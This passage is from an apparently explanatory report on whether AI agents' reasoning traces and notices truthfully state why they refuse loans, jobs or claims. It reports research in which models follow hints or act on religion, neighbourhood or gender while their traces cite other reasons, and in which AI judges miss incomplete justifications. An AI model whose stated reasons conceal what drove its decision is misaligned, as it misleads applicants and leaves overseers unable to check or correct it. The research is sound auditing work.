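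Disclosure also varied with the type of influence. In Young's test, models disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as stolen answers, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Loan files often contain material like the last two types, such as a branch manager's opinion or an earlier refusal by the same agent. If an earlier refusal made a new one more likely, the new decision might well appear in the trace as a fresh assessment.

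Disclosure has improved in some model families but not across models generally, so a lender cannot assume that a newer model's traces are faithful.

### How much an omission proves

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies the reasoning by other means. They accept that traces help people communicate with models and check their work, but they point to cases where the text must have left out part of the calculation. In one, a model wrote that the longest side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct figure of 13 to find the perimeter without noting the correction.

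Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's calculations are spread across a large network, so any short narrative leaves something out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests. Sampling more traces for the same question also made it more likely that at least one would mention the hint.

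They add that hints often affected the answer through the trace, even when the trace did not mention them. A hint might lead a model to write different intermediate steps, which then lead to the hinted answer. The trace would be part of the cause of the answer, but nobody could identify the hint by reading it.

This is a good reason not to dismiss such a trace as irrelevant to the decision, but it doesn't help a lender much. Suppose the applicant's debts led the agent to look for problems, and it then wrote only about her employment and refused her. The trace would have helped cause the refusal, but a notice based on it would omit the debts. Regulation B allows a notice to omit reasons only if they were minor. One trace in ten might mention the debts, but that would help only if the lender ran the agent ten times and knew which trace to believe.

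METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defends traces on different grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It accepts that not everything in a trace should be taken at face value, but asks whether traces contain enough information to be useful. METR treats a trace as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model needs it to complete the task.

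METR gave three models maths problems they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a riddle or a calculation. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without writing out the steps, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue.

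That result depends on a relaxed standard of faithfulness. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace counts as faithful if it works out 16 and then 23, even if it attributes the numbers to a dream. Under the strict standard, which requires the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them.

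The relaxed standard suits someone looking for suspicious behaviour, but a lender also has to identify correctly where its information came from. A trace could correctly calculate debts of 46% of income but cite the application form for figures that came from a credit report. That trace would pass METR's test, but a lender that relied on it might fail to send the FCRA notice.

METR also had another language model read each trace and judge whether the first model had used a clue or solved the problem. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It performed nearly as well with trivial clues, even though the traces often did not disclose that the model had used them. But when a model copies an answer to an impossible maths problem, the trace obviously lacks a solution, whereas a refusal for short employment makes sense whether or not the debts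 contributed.

Barez and colleagues and METR therefore disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. A trace can help a lender decide what to investigate. If it mentions returned payments as a ground for refusal, the lender has reason to test whether they affected the decision, but the lender has little reason to conclude that the debts had no effect just because the trace does not mention them.

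### Why a simple refusal is the harder case

A model computes each token in a single pass through its network, which limits how much it can work out per token. METR argues that there is no strong reason for a clue to appear in the trace if the model can understand it in one pass. When a clue takes more than one pass to understand, the model has to write down some of the steps.

Dhoot and colleagues tested this by replacing the plain hint with a small calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4. Numbering the alphabet from zero makes X 23 and D 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which stands for option C. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following a hint without disclosing it fell to about chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints, but its traces almost always showed the calculation.

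Most of the grounds for refusing the invented applicant are more like the simple hint. A capable model probably needs no written steps to compare 8 months with 12, or to notice the word "returned" beside several payments. Her postcode or writing style could also raise the probability of "refuse" before the model writes anything. But adding up three months of spending from her bank statements takes many steps, so the trace would probably show the total and how the agent reached it.

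The experiments with easy questions are therefore a better guide to such refusals than those with complex clues. Lanham and colleagues found that traces affected answers least on easy science questions, and Boppana and colleagues found that models settled on an answer early when a question tested recall. A trace is most likely to show what drove a decision when the agent does long calculations, but the lender can often check those from the action log anyway. The trace is less reliable for the quick judgements that the log does not explain.

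Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed its trace by subtracting its accuracy without a trace from its accuracy with one. Most models needed a trace to multiply multi-digit numbers, but a trace raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. As models become more capable, they may be able to make more kinds of decisions without written steps.

A lender could run a similar check by having its agent decide 500 old applications twice, once with a trace and once without. If the decisions matched in 480 cases, the agent would rarely need the trace to decide, and the lender would have little reason to expect the trace to include every important factor.

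Models often write down steps they don't need. Dhoot and colleagues tested several kinds of hint that required calculation, and models silently followed no more than 30% of any kind, even when they could work out the hint in one pass. The researchers suspect that training has given models a habit of writing out their steps. But a model can skip steps it writes only out of habit, so its trace is less reliable than if it needed to write them to reach the answer. A lender could not send out notices if up to 30% of them might omit a decisive factor.

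### Summaries and later explanations

A lender that gets only a summary of a model's reasoning cannot tell whether a factor missing from the summary was in the full trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that, on a set of programming problems, the summaries shown to users were about a fifth as long as the original reasoning. It also found that one summary of a mathematical trace covered only the formatting of the answer.

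A model's final answer to the user is even less complete than its reasoning trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and final answers from 10,506 cases in which the 12 models had followed a misleading hint for words related to that hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
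| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained such words, but none of the 819 final answers did. The word search is crude because it counted terms such as "source" and "consistent" as matches for some hints, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A refusal letter drafted by an agent is also a final answer, so a lender that checks only the letter could miss a factor stated in the trace.

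There is less evidence about rationales written after the decision. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition but left out the shortcut it had used. If the lender shows the model its old trace, the rationale will probably repeat any omissions in it. If the model sees only the file and the outcome, its rationale can suggest factors to test, such as the applicant's debts, but the lender has to rerun the agent with lower debts in the file to learn whether they mattered.

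## Does this hold for decisions about loans, hiring and legal claims?

A loan file contains dozens of ordinary facts and often has no single right answer, unlike an exam question. Researchers have therefore begun to test models on applications and legal cases, mostly by changing one fact and comparing the decisions and stated reasons.

### Changing one fact about an applicant

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description, and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For each task, a helper model read 30 of the files and suggested attributes that might affect the decision, such as religion or writing style. The helper then wrote two versions of each file, one that strengthened the attribute and one that removed or reversed it. The tested model reasoned in writing about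 each version and accepted or rejected it.

*effect = share accepted with the attribute − share accepted without it*

The researchers reported an attribute as an unmentioned influence if it pushed decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, and if the traces cited it as a ground in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Merely repeating the fact from the file did not count as citing it.

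In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. The stated reason for the rejection was a high debt-to-income ratio, while the stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Religion was not given as a factor in either trace. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. A notice based on the rejection would have listed "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from Regulation B's own sample form.

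| Attribute in the loan application | Who gained | Models affected | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| English proficiency | Proficient applicants | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Writing style | Formal writers | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnicity, or a name suggesting it | Minority applicants | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religion | Minority religions | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

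In the hiring task, five models selected women more often, by 2.8 to 5.1 points, and five selected people with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans more often, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

Grok 4.1 Fast's responses included demographic facts much more often than the other models' responses did. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, its responses sometimes described such facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers counted these dismissals as citing the attribute, so they could have excluded an attribute that changed Grok's decisions even though its traces called it irrelevant. If a lender copied that false dismissal into a notice, it would mislead the applicant more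 than leaving the attribute out.

The method can find only attributes that the helper model proposes, and a rewritten file may differ in more than the intended attribute. For about a third of the reported effects, the 95% confidence interval included zero. But when Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise an attribute without mentioning it, the method detected 85% of these biases.

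The effects are also averages. A 3.7-point effect means 37 more approvals per 1,000 applications, but it does not identify those 37 applicants. Religion might slightly change everyone's chances, or it might decide the outcome for a few borderline applicants and make no difference to the rest. In the second case, religion would be a principal reason for refusing the borderline applicants, so a lender has to test the individual file as well as the average.

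### Mortgage refusals and their reason codes

Lenders in the United States use nine standard codes to tell the government why they refused a mortgage. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, asked four small open models to decide 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused, and to pick codes for each refusal. Each model decided every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and once with a majority-white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

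Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the New York applications when they came from majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% when the same applications came from majority-white ones. Mistral-7B refused both versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little difference, but the reasons it gave still changed with the neighbourhood. The table covers only applications that the model refused in both versions.

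| Model and applications | Code | Cited, original neighbourhood | Cited, white neighbourhood | What the model had been told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic areas, New York | Collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% | The same loan-to-value ratio |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black areas, Georgia | Credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% | Nothing about credit history |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic areas, New York | Insufficient cash | 35.3% | 18.0% | Nothing about savings |
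| Mistral-7B, Hispanic areas, New York | Other | 51.3% | 7.7% | The code names no factor |

Besides the unequal treatment, the model cited credit history that it had not been given. It did so in nearly half the refusals even for the white neighbourhoods. A compliance officer could catch this by comparing the stated reason with the model's input. The same check would not catch the collateral reason, because the file did contain a loan-to-value ratio.

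None of the nine codes refers to the neighbourhood. If a model refused someone because of her neighbourhood, the only code it could choose would be "other", and she would not learn what counted against her. A lender that makes its agent choose from a fixed list could create the same problem, even though Regulation B requires the lender to add the real reason if the list lacks it.

Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but slightly widened Qwen2.5-7B's. But Llama-3.1-8B's reasons became less equal, because it began to cite credit history more often for the original neighbourhoods than for the white ones. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about prompting in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. In their mortgage experiment, models recommended more refusals and higher interest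 rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and simple changes to the prompt reduced the differences. However, according to Agarwal and colleagues, earlier audits of this kind measured only the decisions, so they could not have detected a change in the reasons.

The large gaps in *Hidden in the Reasons* may not carry over to real lending. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents and omitted credit scores, savings and employment history, which may have given the neighbourhood more influence. The models wrote their reason codes straight after the decision, without a reasoning trace, so the experiment is better evidence about such codes than about traces.

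Other researchers have asked models which facts mattered and compared the answers with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input affected the output. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports that when models classified loan and bankruptcy data, their explanations matched the SHAP values only a little more than half the time. Because SHAP values are estimates, a mismatch does not always mean that the model's explanation was wrong.

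A lender might instead use a scoring model to make the decision and a language model to write the explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at identifying which factors most influenced a separate credit model unless the researchers supplied the ranking. The lender should therefore give the language model the factors behind the score rather than have it infer them.

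### Does the verdict depend on the rule it cites?

Insurers often have to name the policy provision behind a denial, and a model can usually find one that fits. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict depended on the legal authority it named. They used seven open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. When prompted to name the authority they relied on, the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of responses.

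The researchers then kept the facts the same and changed the legal authority. In their example, prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without consent. In one prompt, the researchers ask whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In the other, they ask about Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article in the question should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

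| Material | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The article in question | 31.0% to 65.5% |
| US Supreme Court cases | The area of law in question | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| CaseHOLD, a set of US court rulings | The name of the cited case, to "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | The contractual obligation in question | 43.3% to 50.0% |

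An unchanged verdict can be legitimate. If the facts show no violation of either article, "no violation" is the right answer to both questions. In CaseHOLD, the text around the case name stayed the same, and it may have included enough of the legal argument for the model to choose the right ruling without the name.

Sadhu and colleagues addressed the first problem with a second test that used only cases where the correct answers differed, for example because the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles. A model that correctly applied each authority would change its verdict every time. The models changed theirs in 21.4% to 53.3% of the human rights cases, 33.3% to 66.7% of the Supreme Court cases and 50.0% to 66.7% of the contracts.

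Some of the remaining failures may be mistakes of law, since a model could consider Article 8 carefully and still wrongly conclude that nobody had violated it. Some verdicts also changed for reasons unrelated to the authority. Rewording the human rights question without altering its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Substituting a made-up authority changed 10.0% to 51.7%, and for two of the five models tested it changed more verdicts than substituting a real article did.

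The samples were also small. Most figures are based on 30 cases per model, so one case changes the result by about 3 percentage points, and the contract figures in the second test are based on 12 cases or fewer. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict in 58.6% of cases on one pair of human rights articles, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.4% to 75.9%. Most differences between models could be due to chance. The gap between naming an authority and depending on it appeared in all four kinds of material, so it is a more reliable finding than any ranking of the models.

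An insurer could adapt this test to the case of the hypothetical rehabilitation patient, whose denial letter cites clause 7.2 of her plan. The insurer could remove the clause from the agent's copy of the plan. If the agent still refused the extra ten days, the refusal would not have depended on the clause, even though the letter quoted it correctly.

### Whether a second model notices a missing reason

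Instead of rerunning the agent, a firm might ask another language model to check each trace. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on decisions governed by written rules such as policies, contracts and administrative regulations. In one example, two traces end with the correct decision to reject a claim. The first gives a missed deadline as the reason, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The second takes the waiver into account and gives a different reason, that the policy doesn't cover the loss.

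Software checked 86,784 responses from six models against the conditions, rules and evidence that a full justification needed. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with an incomplete justification, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. Telling the models to cover every condition lowered the average by no more than 2 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the responses to 18 AI evaluators and measured how often each would score a complete justification above an incomplete one. Guessing would give 50%. When the decisions were correct, the best evaluator scored 57.26%, and GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models tested, scored 55.99%. Llama-3.1-70B identified only about one in ten of the incomplete justifications. A model the researchers trained for the task scored 69.24%, but at its normal cut-off it still missed about two-thirds of the incomplete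 justifications.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for legal writing. AI graders often disagreed with the official examiners when grading legal judgments that models had written for a Polish public procurement exam.

*RGDT-Bench* measures whether a justification covers the rules, not whether it reports the cause. In the invented loan refusal, a complete justification would list all three broken rules, even if only one had influenced the agent. So the measure is closer to California's requirement that insurers list all bases for denying a claim than to Regulation B's requirement to give the principal reasons. An evaluator that reads only the file and the trace would probably do no better at identifying the cause, because neither shows what the agent would have decided on different facts.

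### Agents and newer models

Most of these experiments used small or older models that made one decision at a time. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to a multi-step system in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, where committees of agents assessed, debated and voted on job applicants. The researchers also ran 24,000 simulated credit applications through a committee with a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate, followed by an underwriting review. Approval rates were 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points lower for applicants whose income had stopped after a layoff than for those without an interruption, depending on the model and the type of loan. The committees also asked for further investigation of the laid-off applicants more often.

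In the hiring experiment, agents running on GPT-5.4-mini raised concerns about career gaps in their private assessments of 94% of candidates who had a gap and 32% of those who didn't, but the two groups had similar chances of being hired. An employer that copied its reasons for rejecting a candidate from these assessments could therefore cite a career gap that had hardly affected the decision. However, the assessments were fields that the researchers told the agents to fill in, not reasoning traces.

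Tests of more realistic lending and insurance work have mostly measured accuracy. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that leading closed models scored at most 80.8% on mortgage tasks, on a measure that penalises both missed and false findings. It also found that non-English names biased the models' judgement of whether an applicant was foreign. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 insurance claims. The models were weakest at judging what had happened and what had caused it, with 70% to 76% accuracy. Neither benchmark tests whether the stated reasons drove the decisions.

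*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) changed applicants' names in hiring, lending and medical cases. But each of its "agents" was a single call to a model without tools, and the study did not save any reasoning text.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether a frontier model using tools to review a credit or insurance file discloses in its trace what led it to refuse. Existing results give a lender good reason to doubt its agent's traces, but the lender can't use them to estimate how often those traces are wrong.

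The lender would also need to test the agent with its usual settings, because asking for reasons can change the decisions. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a hiring experiment set in Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found that asking for explanations may increase bias. Arcuschin and colleagues, however, found smaller effects than an earlier study of the same CVs, and suggest that written reasoning may have reduced the bias.

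### Testing the invented notice

The hypothetical lender's notice gives "length of employment" as the only reason for refusing the applicant. The lender can test this by changing her time in the job from 8 months to 12 and running the agent again. If the agent still refuses her, that alone does not prove the notice untrue, because her debts might be enough for a refusal however long she has been employed. The lender also needs to test a version of the file in which she breaks only the employment rule, just as Sadhu and colleagues needed cases where the right answers differed.

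The invented results given earlier include both versions. Correcting her employment hardly reduced refusals, and when short employment was the only rule she broke, the agent refused her in 6 of 50 runs. Refusals fell sharply when her debts were lower. Together, these results are strong evidence that the notice is untrue.

| Result of rerunning the agent | What it means for the notice |
|---|---|
| Employment makes little difference in either test, but lower debts greatly reduce refusals | It gives a false reason and omits the real one |
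| Longer employment and lower debts each greatly reduce refusals | It omits a principal reason |
| Only longer employment greatly reduces refusals | The evidence supports it |
| The agent usually refuses for short employment alone and for high debts alone | Either could explain the refusal, so giving only employment is unsafe |

The lender also has to allow for chance. The fall from 47 refusals in 50 runs to 45 with longer employment could easily be random, but the fall to 21 with lower debts is too large to be easily explained that way. Detecting an effect as small as 3.7 points on this file would take roughly 800 runs of each version. If the lender compares many versions, it will find some large differences by chance. Morla and colleagues calculated that when results differ only by random noise, the gap between the highest and lowest of six is, on average, about 2.25 times the gap between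 two.

Regulation B sets no percentage at which a factor becomes a principal reason, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the regulation allows different ways of selecting principal reasons. A factor that accounts for a fall from 47 refusals to 21 should qualify under any sensible approach. Even a notice that passed this test might not tell the applicant what to change, a separate problem that *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines.

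The lender should also vary facts that neither the trace nor its policy mentions. Suppose the applicant's bank statements show monthly donations to a mosque, and deleting the donations cuts refusals from 47 to 10. The notice would be untrue whatever the tests showed about her employment, and the lender would have strong evidence of religious discrimination. If deleting the donations cut refusals only to 45, religion was probably not a principal reason for her refusal. But if the lender found the same 4-point difference across thousands of files, its agent would be refusing some applicants because of their religion, and none of their notices would mention it.

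## Does a true reason tell the person what to change?

A notice can state exactly why a lender refused someone and still not help her get the loan. Recourse is a change the person can make that would alter the decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates the question of why the lender refused an applicant from the question of how she can get the loan in future.

### Three limits that each bar the loan

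Suppose the lender in the invented case no longer lets its agent judge applications and instead uses a rule engine that declines any applicant who breaks one of its three limits. The engine checks length of employment first and stops at the first failure. The applicant's eight months in her job fall short of the limit, so the engine declines her without checking her debts or returned payments. The lender's notice gives "length of employment" as the reason. This is true, because it was the only factor the lender considered, and the action log confirms it.

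The applicant waits four months, has no more returned payments, and applies again. The earlier ones are now more than 90 days old, so they no longer count, but the lender refuses her again because her debts are still 46% of her income. If the first notice had mentioned the debt limit, she could have spent those four months getting her debts below it.

### When one reason is enough

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* adapts a known result in logic to show when this happens. Call a set of facts a ground of refusal if those facts are enough for a refusal whatever the rest of the file contains, and no smaller part of the set would be. Let R₁ to Rₙ be all the grounds in a case. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites and that the applicant can change without asking for something else, such as a smaller loan. Then:

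*the explanation gives recourse if and only if C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to n*

The explanation must cite at least one fact from every ground. If it cites nothing from one of them, that ground will still be enough to refuse the applicant even after she changes every fact cited. Once it cites a fact from each, the facts she leaves alone do not contain a complete ground and so cannot guarantee a refusal, which means that some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

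In the invented case, one ground involves monthly debts and income, another involves time in job, and the third involves returned payments. No fact belongs to more than one ground, so the notice has to cite at least three facts to cover all three grounds.

Citing one fact is enough only if every ground for the denial depends on it. Suppose the lender had two limits instead: debts of no more than 43% of income, and a loan of no more than three times monthly income. Both depend on the applicant's income. If it rose from $4,000 to $5,000 a month, her debts would fall to 37% of her income and she could borrow $15,000, so a notice that cited only her income would give her recourse. A notice that cited only her debts would not, because reducing them would leave her loan limit at $12,000.

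The condition is weak. It requires only that some change to the cited facts would alter the decision. It can be met even if the notice doesn't specify that change or the applicant couldn't make it.

### How often language models leave out a ground

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* turned seven sets of written rules into software and checked every possible combination of facts by computer. Three sets cover US federal benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid), and four control access to computer systems. In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of the refusals with several grounds had no single correct reason that told the person enough to get the refusal reversed. In the seventh, which controls access to shared code, the grounds all involved the user's role, so any single reason was enough.

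Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 sample refusals. In one refusal, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone made it ineligible. Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family followed this explanation, it would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again for owning the home.

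| Models | Explanations that gave recourse, usual prompt | When asked to name every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% | 55% to 91% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% | 84% to 98% |
| 5 frontier models | 92% to 99% | 96% to 99% |

The table covers refusals with several grounds. Reasoning before answering also helped, raising four open models' scores from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. Even so, the frontier models averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more grounds.

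Asking a model to tell the person exactly what would need to change worked less well than asking it for every rule. The request made little difference for the three small models that received it. When software applied the changes they proposed, only 17% to 21% of their explanations led to approval.

Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did not reveal the failures. When one explanation gave recourse and another did not, checking for a reason that the rules had actually returned identified the right one about 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Three language models acting as judges also rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Asking whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named worked much better. GPT-6 Luna then chose the right explanation 97% of the time, though Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time. A lender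 with a rule engine can test this without a judge by changing the cited facts and running the rules again.

Fixed rules determined all these decisions, and the models only explained them. The study therefore shows how usefully a model can describe a rulebook, but not whether its reasoning trace reflects what drove its own decisions. Without access to the rulebook, Gemma-4-31B, the best open model tested, fell from 97% to 58%.

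### When a score or an agent decides

In many scoring models, no single factor bars the loan, but a true reason can still fail to tell the person what change would gain approval. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on three public credit datasets and worked out what each refused person could have changed. With a simple statistical model on one of the datasets, 41.0% of those refused could have gained approval by changing one fact, 36.8% only by changing several, and 22.2% not at all.

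Cheon and colleagues then wrote notices listing the four factors that the attribution method SHAP ranked highest. For the same model, 77.3% of the notices named no factor that would have led to approval if changed alone. That figure may slightly overstate the problem, since some people might have been approved if several of the named factors had changed together.

Some of the changes that would have worked were also bizarre. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. A more complex model would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55% and approved them again below about 50%. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month and could get a loan only by earning at least 581 less. Even if "monthly income" was an accurate reason, it would have been a poor guide to what that person should change.

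If the agent judges the file itself, no rulebook lists the grounds for refusal, and approval is a matter of probability. In the invented reruns described earlier, the agent still refused the applicant in 21 of 50 runs after her debts were lowered. If a notice cited only her debts and she reduced them, she would still have roughly a 40% chance of refusal. Listing all three broken rules would also be wrong, because she might wait four months for a job record that hardly mattered to the agent.

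### Does any law require recourse?

Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, but not to advise applicants on how to get one. Congress did expect the reasons to have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit", according to legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. An applicant could cite that history to argue for a fuller notice, but it does not create a separate duty.

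A lender that checks fewer rules can give fewer reasons. The lender whose engine stopped at the first broken rule probably complied, because it considered nothing else. If the engine had checked all three limits and refused her on all of them, she could argue that each was a principal reason that the lender had to disclose. Some software avoids this problem. Highnote's *Simulate Application Denial*, a guide to a card-issuing platform, describes attaching a reason to each rule in the credit policy and filling the notice from the rules that the application failed.

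Even an accurate ranking of a score's factors can serve the educational purpose poorly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which the notice omits the two factors that would have helped most to correct.

The GDPR's right to an explanation is meant to help people understand and challenge a decision. The CJEU came close to covering what a person could change when it suggested that a controller might state how far different data would have changed the result. In the rule-engine case, the lender would have to vary several facts together to do this. Changing any one fact would still have led to a refusal, which would wrongly suggest that none of them mattered. An incomplete explanation also makes the decision harder to challenge, because an applicant who is told only one ground could disprove it and still lose on the other two.

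Some insurance duties require more. An ERISA denial notice must tell the claimant what else to supply. California requires insurers to list all bases for denying a claim, so the letter would have to include every ground they relied on.

### How many grounds should a notice list?

Listing every ground spares applicants from discovering them one refusal at a time. For someone seeking food assistance or housing, each attempt can mean weeks without help.

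However, the CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asking for every rule also led ten of the 11 small models to cite a larger share of irrelevant facts. A lender could avoid that by taking the list from the rule engine and using the model only to word it.

Lenders may also worry that people will game the rules. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) warns that advice can do harm if it gets someone a loan without making her better able to repay it. An applicant might, for example, move a debt to a lender that does not report to credit bureaus. But it also points out that credit bureaus already offer simulators that show people how to raise their scores.

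A formal offer of recourse can leave some applicants worse off. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), which cites Apple's credit card as a real example of such an offer, models a lender that can accept applicants, reject them or set them a requirement to meet first. With the third option available, the lender may impose a burdensome requirement on people it would otherwise have accepted. This theoretical result concerns conditional offers, so it is a weak argument against fuller notices.

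None of these objections is strong when the grounds are few and each bars the loan by itself. The invented lender could write:

*We refused your application for three reasons, and any one of them would have been enough. Your monthly debts are 46% of your income (our limit is 43%). You have been in your job for 8 months (our minimum is 12). Your bank returned payments unpaid in the last 90 days.*

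If there were seven grounds, the lender could list the four that would take longest to fix and say that others remain. It should also tell the applicant when no change would help. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several grounds rested at least partly on something the person could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. Those percentages give every combination of facts equal weight, so they are not the rates among real applicants.

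### What people do with the reasons they get

Even lenders have doubted that applicants understand their notices. CNNMoney (2014) reported a survey of 200 lenders by VantageScore Solutions, a credit scoring company. More than 75% worried that consumers did not understand the notices, and only 10% thought their customers understood reason codes well. The survey is old and did not include applicants.

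People can act on information about their own credit. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Those who were told they could see their credit score paid late less often, and their scores rose. But a score is not a reason for a refusal, and these borrowers had not just been turned down.

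Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested rejection letters more directly in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship, and chose courses for them to take before reapplying. Some letters ranked three skills to improve, like the reason codes in a credit notice. Others gave one example of a skill profile that would have succeeded.

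The two kinds of letter led to almost the same success rate, 77.2% for reason codes and 78.5% for the example. But when the timetable made the example slow to follow, participants with reason codes found quicker routes, averaging 2.47 semesters against 2.90 for those with the example. The software that produced the letters could not take the timetable into account. Even so, 74% of participants preferred the example. In a later experiment, letters with two examples raised the success rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for reason codes, but they still led to slower plans when the timetable made the examples slow to follow.

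A single weighted score decided those internship applications, so a student could make up for a weak skill with a stronger one. An applicant who must meet three separate limits cannot offset high debts by staying longer in her job, so a short list of reasons would help her less if it left out one of those limits.

One improvement may also undo another. The hypothetical applicant could meet the debt limit by moving to a job that pays $4,300 a month, but her time in the job would restart from zero. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) warn in *Algorithmic Recourse* that examples of a successful application tell people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there".

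## Can the firm obtain, keep and disclose the trace?

A lender can test, correct or defend its stated reasons only if it has records of how its agent reached the decision. Many firms rent their models from outside providers, and the largest providers do not give them the reasoning trace.

### What the vendors return

A firm that rents a model usually accesses it through an application programming interface (API), which lets the firm's software send text to the model and receive the reply.

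| Vendor | Raw trace | Reasoning summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Only if the customer asks for it | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Anthropic | No | Only if the customer asks, on newer models | Yes |
| Google | No | Only if the customer asks, and sometimes empty | Yes |

According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and any summary it returns comes from a different model than the one that did the reasoning. OpenAI also offers a summary in place of the raw text. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary. Chen's hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore examined a kind of text that Anthropic's current models do not return to customers.

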